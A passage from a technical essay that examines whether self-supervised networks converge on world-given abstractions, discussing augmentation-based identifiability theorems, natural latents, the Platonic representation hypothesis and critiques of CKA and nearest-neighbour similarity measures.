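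They use this picture to prove that a simple linear classifier can recover the categories from the network's output with error at most about $\alpha/\rho^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\alpha$ bounds the error of guessing the category from a single view, and $\rho$ measures how hard it is to break a cluster of connected images into separate pieces. In a simplified case where the augmentation adds a little random noise, $\rho$ is at least proportional to the amount of noise times a measure of how well connected the original images are. The engineer controls the noise, but adding more would not help much if there were no intermediate bulldogs.

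### Tests with known latents

The true latents behind photographs are unknown, so a network's output can't be checked against them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore made their own data, using a small neural network to mix five content and five style variables into observations. They trained an encoder on pairs of observations with InfoNCE, then tried to predict the original variables from its output. They measured accuracy with R², the share of a variable's variation that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

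Content scored at least 0.98 in every setting. When all the variables were independent, style scored 0.07 or less, much as the theorem predicts. But the style score rose to 0.37 when the variables within each block were correlated, and to 0.80 when style also depended on content.

The score of 0.80 is compatible with the theorem because style in that setting was a weighted sum of the content variables plus noise, so the content variables predicted much of it. Similarly, a network that can identify a dog's breed can guess its coat colour, even if colour distortion has stopped it from using the coat's colour directly. The engineer can remove the direct evidence for a variable, but the network can still use what the remaining variables imply about it.

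The score of 0.37 is due to spare capacity. Five correlated variables contain less information than five independent ones, and three outputs were already nearly enough to represent the content. The encoder had five outputs, so it could raise its entropy by using the spare capacity for style. The researchers saw the same effect when they gave the encoder more outputs than there were content variables. With too few outputs, it learned a mixture of part of the content. The theorem avoids both problems by assuming that the engineer knows the right number of outputs, which nobody does in practice.

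Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated scenes, provides a more realistic test. Each scene shows a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head above coloured ground, lit by a coloured spotlight. Besides the object's class, ten latents describe the scene: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, three for the hues of the object, ground and spotlight, and one for the spotlight's position. The class, spotlight and ground vary independently, but the object's other properties depend on its class and sometimes on its surroundings; a hare's colour, for example, tends to be similar to that of its surroundings.

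The researchers trained a standard image network with eight outputs, using InfoNCE and different augmentations. They also made some pairs by changing the latents directly and rendering the scene again, which is much closer to the theorem's model. A linear classifier then predicted the object's class from the network's output. Guessing among the seven equally common classes would score about 0.14. The other scores are R² values, averaged over three training runs.

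| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
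| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Scene rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Much of this fits step 1. With the same scenes and network, colour distortion removes nearly all trace of the background's hue, while crops leave the hue perfectly readable and remove the object's position. Using crops and colour distortion together makes the object's class readable, with scores of 0.97 and 1.00. The same combination is important for classifying real photographs with SimCLR. A similar trend, with some caveats, also appears in a set of over a million real images of objects moved by a robot arm.

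### Why the scheme does not settle everything

The scores for class are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Neither a crop nor a colour distortion changes an object's class, for example from hare to teapot, so class should be content in every row of the table. Yet class scored only 0.42 with colour distortion alone, and the network did no better than guessing with small crops alone. Class scored 1.00 when the researchers rendered the scenes again with new hues.

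When colour distortion was added to crops, class, object position, spotlight position and rotation all became much easier to read from the network. This is also odd, because adding the distortion can only reduce the number of things that stay the same between two views. If the network simply kept whatever stayed the same, no score should have gone up, apart from small changes due to chance.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this partly to shortcuts. A network can match two small crops by the colour of the ground alone, as in the example of the dog on the lawn, unless colour distortion removes that cue. The theorem rules out shortcuts because the encoder must use all the content to spread its outputs evenly. In practice, a network only has to distinguish the correct match from a limited number of wrong candidates, which it can do well using only part of the content.

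Augmentations may also create shortcuts. The ground in these scenes has a single adjustable hue, but colour distortion produces a much richer range of colours. Any regularity in how it produces them could help match two views, and the network might learn that regularity instead of the object's class.

Correlated changes are another problem. Suppose an object's width and height are two of the latents, and resizing a crop doubles both. Both count as style because they change, but their ratio stays the same. A network could keep the ratio, and therefore some information about style. The proof excludes such cases by requiring the new values of the style variables to fill a small region in every direction. Augmentations that work on pixels tend to change several latents at once and may not satisfy this condition.

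It can be unclear which properties an augmentation leaves unchanged. With small crops and colour distortion, the spotlight's position scores 0.93 and the object's rotation 0.56. The object's class cannot explain the spotlight score, because the researchers chose the spotlight's position independently of class. Class does not seem to explain all of the rotation score either. When the researchers deliberately changed rotation between views, it scored only about 0.28, which is probably close to what the other content reveals about it. One plausible explanation for the spotlight score is that cropping does not move the spotlight, so the shading on the object still shows where the light came from. The spotlight's position would then be content, even though an engineer who wanted a network to recognise animals did not intend it to be.

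For the argument from shared design, this means that people may choose an augmentation scheme without choosing what it preserves. In another example, adding image rotation to small crops and colour distortion made the background's hue partly readable again, even though colour distortion was still used. R² for a linear prediction of the hue rose from 0 to 0.34. The researchers suggest that each augmentation had less effect when the network was trained with all three.

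The loss also affects what the network recovers. The team repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins, which prevents collapse by discouraging different outputs from carrying the same information. An adjustable weight controls how strongly it does so. With small crops and colour distortion, the background's hue was readable with an R² of 0.85 at the usual weight, compared with 0.02 under InfoNCE. Making the weight ten times larger reduced the hue score to 0.16 and raised the class score from 0.81 to 0.99. The view scheme was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences in hue.

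How much a network recovers also depends on which layer is measured. When views of a scene differed only in hue, the object's position along one axis had an R² of just 0.15 in the final layer, even though the position was the same in every view. In an earlier layer with a hundred outputs, the R² was 0.88. With colour distortion alone, the class score was 0.42 in the final layer and 0.71 in the earlier one. The theorem applies only to the final output, but engineers often use an earlier layer for later tasks.

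Step 1 is therefore too strong. A view scheme strongly influences which latents are easy to read from a network, but so do the data, the loss, the number of outputs and the architecture. The learned abstractions still depend on design, but less on the pairing rule than Step 1 implies.

This makes agreement between learners that share a view scheme slightly stronger evidence that an abstraction is world-given. In the earlier worked example, two such learners had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on a design-given abstraction. The results with Barlow Twins suggest that this may be too high for learners with different losses. If the chance were 70 per cent, agreement would still be weak evidence, raising the probability that the abstraction is world-given from 50 to 58 per cent instead of to 51.

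### Learning from several partial views

An engineer can use more than one division into content and style. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider learners that receive several views at once, each of which depends on only some of the latents. For example, an X-ray may show a patient's broken bone, an MRI scan may show how the break affected nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show whether there is an infection. Each examination reveals only part of the patient's condition, and some of what they reveal overlaps.

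They define the content of any set of views as the latents that affect every view in the set, and prove that a learner can block-identify it. They therefore describe content and style as relative to the views being compared, since a latent that is style for one pair of examinations may be content for another. This resembles the redundancy condition on natural latents, which also concerns what one can learn from each part of a system separately.

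Their main example has six latents and four views:

| View | Latents that affect it |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| D | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views A and B share latents 1, 2, 3 and 5. Adding view C reduces the shared block to 1, 2 and 3, and adding view D leaves only 1 and 2. A learner that always had to match all four views would discard latents 3 to 6 as style. But a learner can identify the block shared by each of the eleven combinations of two or more views, and every latent belongs to at least one of these blocks.

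Training a separate set of networks for each combination would quickly become impractical. Yao and colleagues prove that one encoder per view is enough, provided that it also learns which of its outputs to compare for each combination. The engineer doesn't have to know how many latents a combination shares, but the theorem still assumes that the number of latents behind each view is known and that each view reveals all the latents that affect it. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) likewise presents invariance as the idea that connects research on recovering hidden causes.

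Adding views weakens the engineer's control over the result, because a learner can keep information that a single comparison would have discarded. With medical examinations, the overlap between views also comes mainly from the patient's body. An engineer chooses to pair an X-ray with an MRI scan of the same person, but a fracture affects both images regardless of that choice.

The available views still limit what the learner can separate. In the example, latents 1 and 2 affect all four views, so they appear together in every shared block, and the learner may recover only a blend of them. Isolating latent 1 in this way would require a fifth view that depends on it but not on latent 2. Whether an engineer can supply that view depends on the available instruments and on whether the two latents ever have separate effects.

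## The choice of pairs inside the theories that predict convergence

A believer in natural abstractions could accept that pairing rules affect what networks learn and still argue for agreement on theoretical grounds. Two theories support this argument mathematically. The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which one agent's concepts must translate into another's. The Platonic representation hypothesis includes a derivation in which idealised learners reach the same representation from images and from text. Both theories start with pairs of observations and the probability of each pair, and assume that the learners share them.

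### Concepts that must translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two separate chunks of gas in one container. Alice and Bob may still explain the connection between the chunks with different latents. Alice might use the temperature, while Bob might use a complete record of how the gas between the chunks moved. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

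The answer depends on two conditions. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$
P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)
$$

A latent is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

$$
\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)
$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature comes very close in the gas example. Measuring either chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and once Alice knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the molecules in the other.

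The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Once the mediator is fixed at one value, the two parts are independent, so anything Alice computes from the first part is independent of anything she computes from the second. But she can compute the redundant latent from either part, and the two answers always match. Two independent quantities can match every time only if each has just one possible value, so the value of the mediator determines the value of the redundant latent.

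The theorem also tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the mediator misses its condition by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and the redundant latent misses its own by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the mediator leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is almost redundant, since the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. So by the theorem, the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

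Wentworth and Lorell use this result to answer the question about translation. If Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables and both of their latents mediate, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so the main theorem implies that it is a function of Bob's mediating latent. Conversely, Bob could choose $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. To guarantee translation in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

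Alice and Bob may disagree about the rest of the world, but they must give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents can agree on "some way to break up X" (all the observables) into these two parts. In self-supervised learning, the view scheme provides the parts and strongly affects their probabilities.

The theorem concerns translation, and a system might never learn the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect many systems to learn it. A natural latent contains the least information that can mediate between the parts, so a system with limited bandwidth has a reason to use it when predicting one part from the other. It also contains the most information that is redundant across the parts, which is useful to a system that must reason reliably when any one input might fail. But both reasons depend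 on which parts the system has to relate to each other.

### Natural latents of the four images

In the world of red and blue cubes and balls, the choice of pairs determines which feature is the natural latent. Under the shape-sharing rule, shape is an exact natural latent of the pair, because either view shows the shape and the two hues are independent given the shape. Under the hue-sharing rule, hue is the exact natural latent by the same reasoning.

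Let Alice be a learner trained with the shape-sharing rule and Bob one trained with the hue-sharing rule. Each sees every image a quarter of the time, so they agree about the probabilities of single images. But a red cube followed by a blue cube makes up one-eighth of Alice's pairs and none of Bob's. Because they disagree about the probabilities of pairs, the theorem doesn't apply. Shape and hue are independent in this world, so their latents don't translate, and someone who knows Alice's latent still has a full bit of uncertainty about Bob's.

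Accurate learning from the same images is not enough for the theorem to apply. In this example, each learner is right about its own data, but the theorem's conditions are not met, so the example is not a counterexample.

Now suppose that the engineer redraws the hue in only half of the pairs. Shape is still exactly redundant, but it no longer explains everything that the views share. The hues match in three-quarters of the pairs: the half where the engineer left the hue alone, and half of the rest by luck. For a given shape, red with red and blue with blue each have probability 3/8, while the two mixed combinations each have probability 1/8. If shape mediated, all four probabilities would be 1/4. The size of the error is

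$$
2 \cdot \tfrac{3}{8} \log_2 \frac{3/8}{1/4} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \log_2 \frac{1/8}{1/4} \approx 0.439 - 0.250 = 0.189
$$

Shape fails the mediation condition by about 0.19 bits. Adding the first view's hue to the latent would fix mediation but make redundancy worse, because the second view leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about that hue.

Part of the guarantee still holds. Because shape remains redundant, any latent that fully explains these pairs must determine it. If a second learner's latent fully explained the same pairs, it would also determine shape, although it might contain some information about hue as well.

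### Three definitions of what two views share

Information theorists had already studied what two observations have in common. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner defined it as the most informative quantity that someone could compute with certainty from either observation alone:

$$
K(X_1; X_2) = \max_{W} H(W) \quad \text{where} \quad W = f(X_1) = g(X_2)
$$

$H(W)$ is the entropy of $W$ in bits, and the best $W$ is the common part. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates the common part with two traffic-monitoring systems from different manufacturers. One labels a passing vehicle "car", while the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". Both labels show that it is a light vehicle, but only the second shows which kind, so "light vehicle" belongs to the common part and "sedan" does not.

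The requirement on $W$ is the redundancy condition, so the common part is the largest redundant latent. Its entropy can't exceed the mutual information of the two observations, which is the average number of bits that either observation reveals about the other. Karakasis and Saad explain that the two quantities are equal exactly when the observations are independent given the common part, which is the mediation condition. So when they are equal, an exact natural latent exists, and it is the common part, apart from relabelling.

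| Pairing rule | Mutual information | Common part | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw hue in every pair | 1 bit | Shape, 1 bit | Shape |
| Redraw shape in every pair | 1 bit | Hue, 1 bit | Hue |
| Redraw hue in half of the pairs | 1.19 bits | Shape, 1 bit | None |
| Redraw nothing | 2 bits | Shape and hue, 2 bits | Shape and hue |

Content, as defined for the theorem about augmentations, is a third way to describe what two views share. Because the theorem assumes an image reveals every latent, content is always redundant and part of the common part. But the common part can contain more, such as the ratio of an object's width to its height when resizing a crop scales both together.

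*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where the definitions coincide. Each view contains shared latents and latents of its own, all these groups are independent of one another, and all the latents behind a view can be recovered from it. The common part is then exactly the block of shared latents. This block also mediates between the views, because nothing else connects them, so it is a natural latent as well. This case covers the first two rows of the table. In the third row, content and the common part are both still shape, but the hues remain connected, which rules out an exact natural latent.

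The exact definitions are also sensitive to small changes in the pairs. If the engineer redraws nothing, the common part is shape and hue. If the engineer redraws the hue in one pair in a hundred, neither view determines the other's hue with certainty, so the common part drops from two bits to one. Yet each view leaves only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the other's hue, so shape and hue together are still a very good approximate natural latent. Natural latents' tolerance for error matters even more for continuous measurements. Karakasis and Saad note that two jointly Gaussian quantities, however strongly correlated, have no Gács-Körner common information unless one completely determines the other.

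The exact definitions depend on some pairs never occurring. If every image could appear with every other, anything computable from both views would take the same value for all images, so the only common part would be a constant. An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, says that exact natural latents require probabilities of zero and approximate ones require probabilities near zero. In the four-image world, the engineer creates the zeros by never pairing a cube with a ball, or red with blue.

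### The Platonic derivation

Huh and colleagues derive convergence in an idealised world made up of a sequence of events $z_1, \ldots, z_T$. A camera, a microphone or a person writing a description can observe each event. Every kind of observation is reversible, so each event has exactly one image and no two events share an image.

The learner in this world plays a matching game over time. A positive pair is two observations from nearby moments, and a negative pair is two observations drawn independently. If $T_{\text{window}}$ is the longest gap that counts as nearby, the probability of drawing $x_a$ and $x_b$ as a positive pair is

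$$
P_{\text{co}}(x_a, x_b) \propto \sum_{|t - t'| \le T_{\text{window}}} P(X_t = x_a,\, X_{t'} = x_b)
$$

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all pairs are positive. By Bayes' rule, the best possible guess about whether a pair is positive uses the log odds

$$
\log \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x_a, x_b)}{P(\text{negative} \mid x_a, x_b)} = \log \frac{P_{\text{co}}(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + \log \frac{q}{1 - q}
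$$

The last term is the same for every pair. The term before it is the pointwise mutual information of $x_a$ and $x_b$, which is high when they occur together more often than by chance. This information is the logarithm of the positive-pair kernel from the four-image example. If the learner scores a pair by the dot product of its two representations, the ideal learner's scores equal the pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

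The step from images to text uses the assumption that observations are reversible, so each event has its own image and its own description. Two images therefore occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two descriptions. As a result, an image learner and a text learner reach the same similarity scores, which depend on the events rather than on pixels or words.

The argument works only if both learners define "nearby" the same way. If the image learner pairs frames less than a second apart and the text learner pairs sentences about moments in the same afternoon, their co-occurrence probabilities will differ, and so, generally, will their ideal representations. The statistical property of the world that learners converge on therefore depends partly on the time window.

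Huh and colleagues name SimCLR as an instance of the general setting, although its pairs come from augmentation. The formula for the log odds still holds with the augmentation's probabilities in place of $P_{\text{co}}$, but those probabilities no longer describe how often events happen close together. Changing the augmentation can therefore change the endpoint of convergence. In the four-image world, the ideal score for a red cube and a blue cube is one bit under the shape-sharing rule and minus infinity under the hue-sharing rule, where the pair never occurs.

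A pair that never occurs has an ideal score of minus infinity, which a network can't produce. The Platonic proof that a representation can match the ideal scores exactly assumes that they are finite, so it requires every pair to be possible. An exact natural latent that contains any information, by contrast, requires some pairs never to occur. The Platonic proof also requires each event to co-occur with itself much more often than with other events. Huh and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently smooth world or a sufficiently high sampling rate could satisfy this, and an engineer often chooses the sampling rate.

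Huh and colleagues present the derivation as one candidate for what representations converge to, and accept that it holds strictly only for reversible observations. A crop is not reversible, since it discards the rest of the photograph. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" is. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) instead assumes a hidden space from which a separate generator produces each kind of observation, and describes learning as reversing those generators. This version has no time window. But Hyvarinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that a learner usually cannot reverse an unknown generator from single observations alone, so it still has to find extra information.

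One small study gives some evidence that different pairing rules can produce similar representations. Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that lay at most four pixels apart in small photographs, and calculated the pointwise mutual information of their colours. They also put 20 colour words into short sentences and measured the distances between the sentences in two language models. When they turned each set of measurements into a three-dimensional layout of colours, the layouts were roughly alike, and all resembled a standard map of human colour perception. The layouts from the language models did not use the four-pixel rule, so that rule cannot explain the match. Human vision might still explain part of it, because the people who wrote the training text could see the colours they described.

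### Parts that nobody invented

Both theories have a reasonable defence against the charge that they take a designer's choice for granted. Wentworth and Lorell write that they typically picture $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separated in time or space, although the mathematics does not require it. Two chunks of gas at opposite ends of a container are separate whether or not anyone decides to compare them. Huh and colleagues likewise define their pairs by closeness in time, and mention closeness in space as an alternative. By contrast, a blue copy of a photograph of a brown dog exists only because an engineer made it. Karakasis and Saad draw a similar distinction between views people observe and views they construct.

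Pairing by time leaves an engineer less freedom, as a film of the four-image world shows. Suppose that every minute there is a 1 per cent chance that someone replaces the object with one of random shape, and a 50 per cent chance that someone resets the light to a random colour, which sets the object's hue. For simplicity, suppose also that the engineer pairs frames a fixed time apart. Frames one minute apart share about 0.95 bits of information about shape and 0.19 bits about hue. At ten minutes, they share 0.72 bits about shape and almost nothing about hue, and at ten hours they share almost nothing about either.

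The engineer can change whether hue is worth keeping by changing the gap between paired frames. But no gap makes hue more useful than shape for matching frames, because shape always lasts longer. The hue-sharing augmentation reverses this order. When the pairs come from the film, the world determines how features rank, and the engineer only decides how many of the top-ranked features the network should keep.

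Separating the parts still leaves open how far apart and how large they should be. Two chunks of gas that nearly touch affect each other in ways that their temperature doesn't explain. Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two halves, because treating each roll as a separate part gives a much weaker guarantee. The earlier post notes that two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, since neither flip reveals the bias with any precision. It is also unclear whether many different ways of dividing a system lead to the same latent, and a defender of the hypothesis needs them to do so fairly often.

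If, as this defence holds, the theories concern parts that the world has already separated, then they do not cover networks trained on recoloured crops or any agreement among those networks. A defender cannot cite that agreement as a success for the theorems without first showing that the augmented pairs have the same latents as pairs from the world.

### Guarantees for learners with different pairs

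The natural latents theorem can already cover some learners trained on different pairs. Suppose a third learner, trained without any redrawing, keeps both shape and hue. Its latent also mediates between the views in Alice's pairs, since it contains everything in the first view. Alice's latent, shape, must therefore be a function of it. Alice's latent cannot be translated back into the third learner's, because shape alone does not determine hue. The theorem requires one learner's latent to mediate between the views in the other's pairs, but that learner need not have trained on them.

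A researcher could test this with real networks by taking pairs made under one view scheme and measuring how much the first view still reveals about the second once the other network's representation of the first view is known. If that amount is close to zero, the representation must at least approximately contain any concept that both views nearly determine. The concept might still be hard to find. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents.

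Alice and Bob fail this test however the researcher arranges it, because each has discarded what the other kept. If both watched an object whose shape and hue stayed the same, Alice's latent would not explain the hue and Bob's would not explain the shape. No theorem could guarantee a translation between the two latents. A general result would have to exclude such cases, perhaps by covering only learners that keep enough information to explain a common set of pairs from the world.

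It would also have to allow for small differences. Wentworth and Lorell let mediation and redundancy hold approximately, but their translation theorem assumes that the agents agree exactly about the observables. Even two engineers who crop and recolour photographs rarely use the same settings, so their networks would not meet that condition.

Under the Platonic derivation, learners with different pairs probably won't arrive at identical similarity scores. A weaker theorem could show that a broad class of pairing rules puts the same properties first, as every useful gap between frames does in the film. It would need to assume something about the world, such as that some properties last much longer or extend much further than others.

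## What comparisons of trained models show

Experiments can help determine whether learners with different pairing rules put the same properties first. Researchers can show the same photographs to several trained networks and measure how similarly the networks arrange them. But few experiments change only the augmentation. Most published comparisons use ready-made networks that differ in many ways at once, so a difference in similarity could have several causes.

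### Two similarity scores

One network might represent a photograph with 384 numbers and another with 1,024, and the tenth number in one has no particular connection to the tenth in the other. Similarity scores therefore compare how the inputs relate to each other inside each network.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts with a table for each network. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$, which is usually large when the network treats them as similar. Centring adjusts the entries so that every row and column averages zero. If $\bar{K}^A$ and $\bar{K}^B$ are the centred tables, the score is

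$$
\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar{K}^A_{ij}\,\bar{K}^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar{K}^A_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar{K}^B_{ij})^2}}
$$

CKA works much like a correlation between the two tables. It is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if their patterns have nothing in common. Researchers call it a global measure because it uses every pair of inputs, including those far apart.

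The mutual nearest neighbours score, which Huh and colleagues used for their main evidence, is local. For each of $n$ inputs, it takes the $k$ closest other inputs in each network, $N^A_k(i)$ and $N^B_k(i)$, and finds the share that appear in both lists:

$$
s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A_k(i) \cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}
$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a terrier are a poodle, a wolf and a cat in one network, and a poodle, a wolf and a rug in another. Two of the three neighbours match, so the terrier contributes two-thirds. The score ignores distances, so it would be the same if the wolf were twice as far from the terrier in the second network.

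### A high score with different leading latents

In the world of four images, suppose that one engineer redraws the hue in half of the pairs and never changes the shape. Another redraws the shape in half of the pairs and never changes the hue. If both networks have four outputs and train perfectly, their dot products equal the values of the positive-pair kernel. The first network records shape at full strength and hue more weakly, while the second does the reverse. Centring subtracts 1 from every value, which gives these entries for the red cube:

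| Red cube compared with | Hue redrawn in half of the pairs | Shape redrawn in half of the pairs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Blue cube | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Red ball | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ball | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The products average 1.25, and the squares of each network's entries average 1.5. The other three images give the same averages, so CKA is 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83. This score looks like close agreement, even though the two networks have different leading latents. Most of the score comes from the first row, which compares the red cube with itself.

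The neighbour score gives the opposite impression, because it is 0 with $k = 1$. The red cube's nearest neighbour is the blue cube in the first network and the red ball in the second, and the other images' nearest neighbours differ in the same way.

CKA also depends on how many outputs the networks have. With only two outputs each, the first network would keep only shape and a constant, and the second only hue and a constant. CKA would then be 0, even though neither engineer had changed the pairing rule.

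The correct matching's CKA of 0.83 is below the average for a random matching. There are 24 ways to match the second network's four images to the first network's. Eight give a CKA of 1 and sixteen give 0.83, so the average is 0.89.

### Agreement above chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that chance also distorts comparisons between real networks. When networks describe each input with many numbers and the test has few inputs, CKA can be high for unrelated representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks are more likely to produce a good match by luck because they have more layers to compare.

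Their correction, or calibration, shuffles the inputs of one network many times and calculates the score for each shuffle. In a comparison of photographs with captions, this means giving the photographs the wrong captions. The score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero, $\tau$, and the calibrated score is

$$
s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)
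$$

For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. If researchers report the best match among many layers, they also take the best match in each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the corresponding correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, chance overlap is only about 0.01, regardless of the network's width. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

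The surviving agreement matters for the argument from shared design because no single pairing rule covers all the models, as in Huh and colleagues' comparison. The models included DINOv2, a self-supervised network that learns partly by matching crops of the same image, as well as masked autoencoders and language models.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the finding about CKA. They argue that calibrating the best match subtracts a threshold set by whichever layers have the highest chance scores, even if other layers produced the match. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The test included only three LLaMA-1 sizes, so that trend is weak evidence on its own. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed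 middle or final layer, larger models still tended to score higher in all four families they tested. Whether networks converge globally is therefore unsettled.

The trend in nearest neighbours is not completely secure either. Using Huh and colleagues' data preparation, which limits extreme values before putting all representations on a common scale, Shi and colleagues found that agreement between models in the BLOOMZ family correlated with size at 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours at middle depth. Without that limit, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. A claim that larger models agree more can thus depend on a processing step unrelated to the models' training.

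### Neighbours, distances and the size of the test

The two scores could differ because one measures local structure and the other global structure, or because one compares neighbours and the other distances. To separate these explanations, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) added a global score that does not compare distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, then counts how many links the two networks share. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would predict, and more capable models generally shared more.

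They then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour if its length differed between the networks. When a 10 per cent difference in length cut the credit to about 0.39, local agreement fell to 39 per cent of its original level and global agreement to 35 per cent. When a 1 per cent difference cut the credit by a similar amount, both fell to about 6 per cent. The trend with capability also weakened. This suggests that the networks agree much more on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

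The evidence that this agreement is global is weaker than it appears. The shortest set of links always joins each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the global score largely measures the same thing as a local score.

The neighbour score also depends on the number of test images. With ten neighbours and 256 images, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.091 between vision and language models. With 16,384 images, it was 0.0085. Adding images gives each one more close neighbours, so two models are less likely to agree on the nearest ten. The score of 0.0085 is still about 14 times the chance level, compared with 2.3 times for the score of 0.091.

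Models that shared more of their design continued to agree on finer distinctions, which gives some indication of what shared design contributes. Each time the number of images doubled, the median overlap fell by about a third for pairs of one vision and one language model, about 14 per cent for pairs of vision models, and less than 1 per cent for pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. But the pairs also differed in whether both models received the same kind of input, so the comparison does not isolate the pairing rule.

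### Similarity before training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models agreed with each other more than trained ones did. They studied 16 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and also compared randomly initialized versions of the 14 smaller models. The average CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. If agreement between networks shows that they have learned about the world, untrained networks should agree much less than trained ones.

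With only 800 problems and models this wide, chance could have inflated both CKA values. But it cannot explain the same pattern in nearest-neighbour overlap, which was 0.592 before training and 0.435 after, because chance overlap with five neighbours would be less than 0.01.

An untrained network has no training data, objective or learned concepts. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to common features of the architecture, such as each layer adding its output to its input. The problems may also contribute, since two texts with many words in common can produce similar internal states even in a random network. A high similarity score alone therefore does not show that networks have discovered the same abstraction.

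Usama and Chang go further and argue that models start out similar and become less so as they learn. That may be too general, because similarity varies greatly between layers. The middle layers of the trained models had an average CKA of 0.944, above the untrained average. Even if training does reduce overall similarity, the similarity that remains could have a different source from the similarity before training. For example, two people who both guess "sparrow" for every bird may disagree more once they learn to identify birds, but they will also share real knowledge that they lacked before.

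The study also found that, on average, the models were more similar on problems that most of them failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. In mathematics, however, similarity was higher on easier problems. At least in the other subjects, a high score is not a sign that models have represented a problem correctly.

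### What the training objective contributes

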